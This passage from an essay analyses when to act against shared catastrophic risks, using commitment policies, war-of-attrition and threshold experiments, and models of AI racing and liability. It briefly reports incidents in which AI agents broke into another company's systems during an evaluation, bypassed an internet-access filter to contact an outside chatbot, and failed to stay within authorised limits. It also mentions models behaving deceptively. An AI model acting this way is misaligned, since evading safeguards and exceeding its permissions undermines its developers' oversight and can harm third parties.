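A regulator can reduce the conflict by changing some parts of a rule less often than others. The review dates and the procedure for changing the limits can stay fixed for decades while the limits change, as they did under the Montreal Protocol.

### Commitments under pressure

Under all these rules, people must make a sacrifice later, and they may be strongly tempted to postpone it when the time comes. Choosing a whole plan in advance, as Quinn's self-torturer should, helps only if people keep to it. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments wouldn't, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that regulation would eventually have to back those commitments.

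In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

Karnofsky had foreseen this pressure and suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for cases where a developer who ignores them is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's exception is broader, since it can apply even when the competitor is just as careful. Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. But a promise gives other people little protection if its maker can withdraw it as soon as it becomes a burden.

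OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in 2026, but only after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. It announced the pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run resumed.

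On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use that gave them access to tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

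These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down voluntarily. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra resembles an if-then commitment, because OpenAI did it in response to test results, before the public could use the model. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. The pauses in training also followed incidents, which are easier to recognise than a dangerous ability but come after the harm has begun.

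*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI developers have already gone past conditions that, a few years ago, would have seemed obvious reasons to stop. A commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause once AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. AI models have since done these things, or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause now.

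This conclusion is hasty, because anyone choosing a condition with hindsight can pick one that has already been met. A researcher in 2020 might also have set the condition too low, since deception in a laboratory test can turn out to be harmless. But the example shows how easily people get used to something they once expected to alarm them. To prevent this, a commitment can name someone outside the company to decide whether its condition has been met, and set a deadline for the response.

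## Waiting when several parties must act

The best time to act can depend on what others will do, as in Anthropic's exception for cases where a competitor is close behind. If one country's spending on prevention protects every country, each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Companies have a reason to launch a technology before it is safe if the first to launch gets most of the reward.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

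Suppose two countries face the same danger, and either can end it for both by paying 20. If neither ever pays, each loses 40 on average. The table shows what each country loses.

| | B pays | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 20, B 20 | A 20, B 0 |
| A waits | A 0, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Each country would pay if it were sure that the other wouldn't, but would rather leave the bill to the other.

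Now suppose the countries can choose when to pay, and the danger does each of them 1 unit of damage a month until one does. A country on its own would pay at once. When there are two, waiting another month does a country 1 unit of damage but saves it 20 if the other pays in that month. The damage equals the expected saving when each country has a 5 percent chance of paying in any month, so it takes about 10 months on average before either does. By then each has suffered 10 units of damage, and one of them must still pay the 20. Each loses 20 on average, which is as much as paying the whole bill at the start and twice the 10 each would have paid by splitting it then.

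With ten countries, the average wait rises to 18 months. Together they suffer 180 units of damage because each hopes to avoid paying 20.

Economists call this kind of standoff a war of attrition, which Fudenberg and Koh trace to Maynard Smith's 1974 work. The wait is long because nobody knows who will give in. If everyone expects a particular country to pay, perhaps because it is the richest, that country has no reason to hold out. Agreeing on who is responsible can therefore shorten the wait even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

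### Experiments with a shared threshold

Preventing a catastrophe often takes contributions from many parties, and nobody is safe until the total is large enough. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had groups of six students play a game with this structure. Each player started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, the players would probably lose the money they had kept.

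When failure carried a 90 percent risk of losing the money players had kept, half of the groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. When the risk was 50 percent or lower, groups generally failed. A player who pays a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. A player who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 at a 90 percent risk and €20 at a 50 percent risk, so at 50 percent players have no financial reason to contribute.

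Those players knew the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups still cooperated when the size of the loss was uncertain, but not when the location of the threshold was uncertain. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to collapse.

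They put 500 students in groups of ten and let each student buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. The threshold averaged 150 chips, but its range differed between groups.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the buyer gets their own €0.05 back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 20 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which saves the buyer €0.75 on average, so a selfish player won't buy it. The saving covers the cost only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. The results changed sharply at about that width.

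| Range of the threshold | Average saving to the buyer of one more chip | What the ten groups achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | – | 8 avoided the catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30 percent chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 1 had a 7 percent chance of avoiding it |

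Buying more chips was still best for the group in every row. Even with the widest range, another chip cost €1 and gave the ten players €2 between them. A single planner would have bought enough to be safe at any possible threshold.

These results seem to favour waiting until scientists have located the threshold, because better knowledge could lead countries to cooperate as well as improve their decisions. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this by giving some groups better information about the threshold halfway through a ten-round game. Groups of six began by knowing only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Those that learned nothing more had a 42 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 didn't help. Learning that it was between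 $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, compared with 90 percent for groups that knew from the start that it was $120.

There were only ten groups of each kind, so the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance. Even among the ten groups with the precise news, only two contributed enough to guarantee their safety, which would have taken $22 from each member if shared evenly.

The same researchers describe a harder case in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Groups of five expected a threshold of about 100 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was about 150 and responded by contributing more. But a group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the remaining rounds, so a group that had contributed fewer than 50 by then could no longer reach 150. The researchers conclude that such a warning may help groups reach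 the original target but may not be enough for the new one.

A government that waits for scientists to locate a threshold therefore needs a very precise estimate early. Current estimates for the Atlantic circulation are far too imprecise, and Barrett and Dannenberg expect early-warning signals to arrive late.

Governments may still be able to cooperate despite these results. In the game with a threshold between $0 and $240, groups gave $101 on average, compared with the total of about $11 expected from self-interest alone. Governments can also make binding promises in a treaty, which the players couldn't do.

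### Racing to launch first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to launch artificial general intelligence. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $I$ the cost of launching, $\pi$ the probability that the launch is safe, and $D$ the loss to each player in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

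$$\text{leader: } \pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The catastrophe harms both players equally, so the term containing $D$ drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever $\pi V$ exceeds $I$, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan uses "suicide region" for the cases in which players launch for this reason even though they expect to lose by launching.

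Suppose that the prize is worth 100, launching costs 10, and the launch has an 80 percent chance of being safe.

| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Payoff from launching first | Payoff if the rival launches first | Launching is better if the rival's chance of launching anyway is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 0% |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 65% |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 96.5% |

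Launching first beats following by 70 in every row. In the last two rows, both players would be better off if nobody launched.

The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the other launches at once and with the same risk. The last column of the table allows for the chance that the rival never launches, in which case neither player gains or loses anything. A worse catastrophe then does make players more cautious, because holding back might prevent it. Delay could also make the launch safer. If the rival would launch later at a risk of 10 percent instead of 20, a player in the middle row would lose 100 on average by holding back, compared with 130 by launching now.

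Tan cites a 2025 RAND study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that stable cooperation is possible when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating. Whether fear of catastrophe can slow a race therefore depends on what each player believes about the other.

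The race gets worse when a player believes that its own launch would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own launch would be safe with 80 percent probability and its rival's with 70 percent, it has an extra reason to go first. In the middle row, this adds 100 to the value of going first, and the amount grows with the size of the catastrophe. Both players can believe that they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

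### Liability and sharing the prize

One of Tan's two proposals for restoring caution is a penalty that falls only on the player who launches, so that it doesn't cancel out. If a launcher had to pay $2D$ in a catastrophe, it would launch only when a planner who cared about both players would. Nobody could collect the penalty after a real catastrophe, so Tan would have developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they launched without an independent safety certificate.

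A penalty that a launcher is certain to pay can be smaller than one it pays only if a catastrophe happens. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and each party would lose 1,000, a certain penalty of 400 has the same effect as a 20 percent chance of paying 2,000. But no deposit could match the loss of civilisation, and Tan accepts that liability works best for disasters that people would survive.

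His other proposal is to share the prize. If the follower received half of it, launching first would bring no advantage, only the cost of launching. In the example with a loss of 1,000, giving the follower about 49 percent would make the players as cautious as the planner. This seems hard to enforce, since Tan assumes the winner gains complete military and economic dominance. An agreement to share is more credible between companies that remain subject to the law.

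Tan also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race, because it would change only the players' estimates of $D$. OpenAI's pauses after its agents broke into another company's systems are some evidence against this. A disaster can also change what rivals expect of each other, and those expectations matter a great deal once rivals have some chance of restraining one another.

### Whether rivals stop when one does

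One company's restraint has more influence in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, where the hazard comes from developing the most advanced technology. A company that stops developing keeps earning money from what it has already built, but can't start again. If its rival isn't advancing, a company should stop once the hazard rate exceeds the growth rate of its profits. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because whichever stops there knows that its rival will then have no reason to continue.

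The argument fails if each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped. Each may then keep racing because the other is racing, until a disaster is certain. This can't happen if they learn sooner, but each company would still rather stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The race then becomes a war of attrition in which both companies put off stopping.

A company may also suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both keep going until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, improving monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Very fast monitoring makes an early stop possible again.

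Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about acting alone. In his illustrative model, three racing AI companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. A common limit on the share of their resources spent on research would stretch that to 69 months. Restraint by one company doesn't slow the race, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up. The race slows to the coordinated pace if every company immediately publishes its findings about capabilities, because no company can get ahead.

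The models differ mainly on whether a rival wants to keep racing after one company stops. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that two countries can both prefer a mutual pause if they consider a catastrophe worse than losing the race. They still need to trust each other, because a country that pauses alone may lose. Older work can't settle the question. *The AGI race and existential risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, adds market structure to an earlier model in which developers sacrifice safety for speed. But Fudenberg and Koh point out that the earlier model is static, so developers can't respond to each other's moves.

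### What an agreement would have to change

When each country is waiting for others to pay, an agreement has to make it expensive to stay out. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that tariffs on countries that don't cut their emissions could do the same for a climate agreement. They also cite an experimental game in which a compulsory halfway target modestly improved a group's chance of reaching the final one. A government that has to meet an interim target can't leave everything until the end.

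Companies racing each other each need assurance that the others will stop too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused as well, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh report. If both men meant what they said, their companies are closer to the trust problem than to Tan's race, in which each would launch regardless of what the other intended.

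Other companies supported Amodei's later call for a slowdown, which may have raised trust between them, but a company gives up nothing until it has to stop. To know whether a rival has slowed down, a company would need reports from inspectors with access to the rival's unreleased models and records of its computing use. METR's study of Anthropic shows that a company will let outsiders in, but rivals would also need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

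With inspections alone, each company might still wait for another to stop first. A common stopping date would reduce that problem if the agreement covered every company able to take the lead and inspectors could report a violation before the violator got far ahead.
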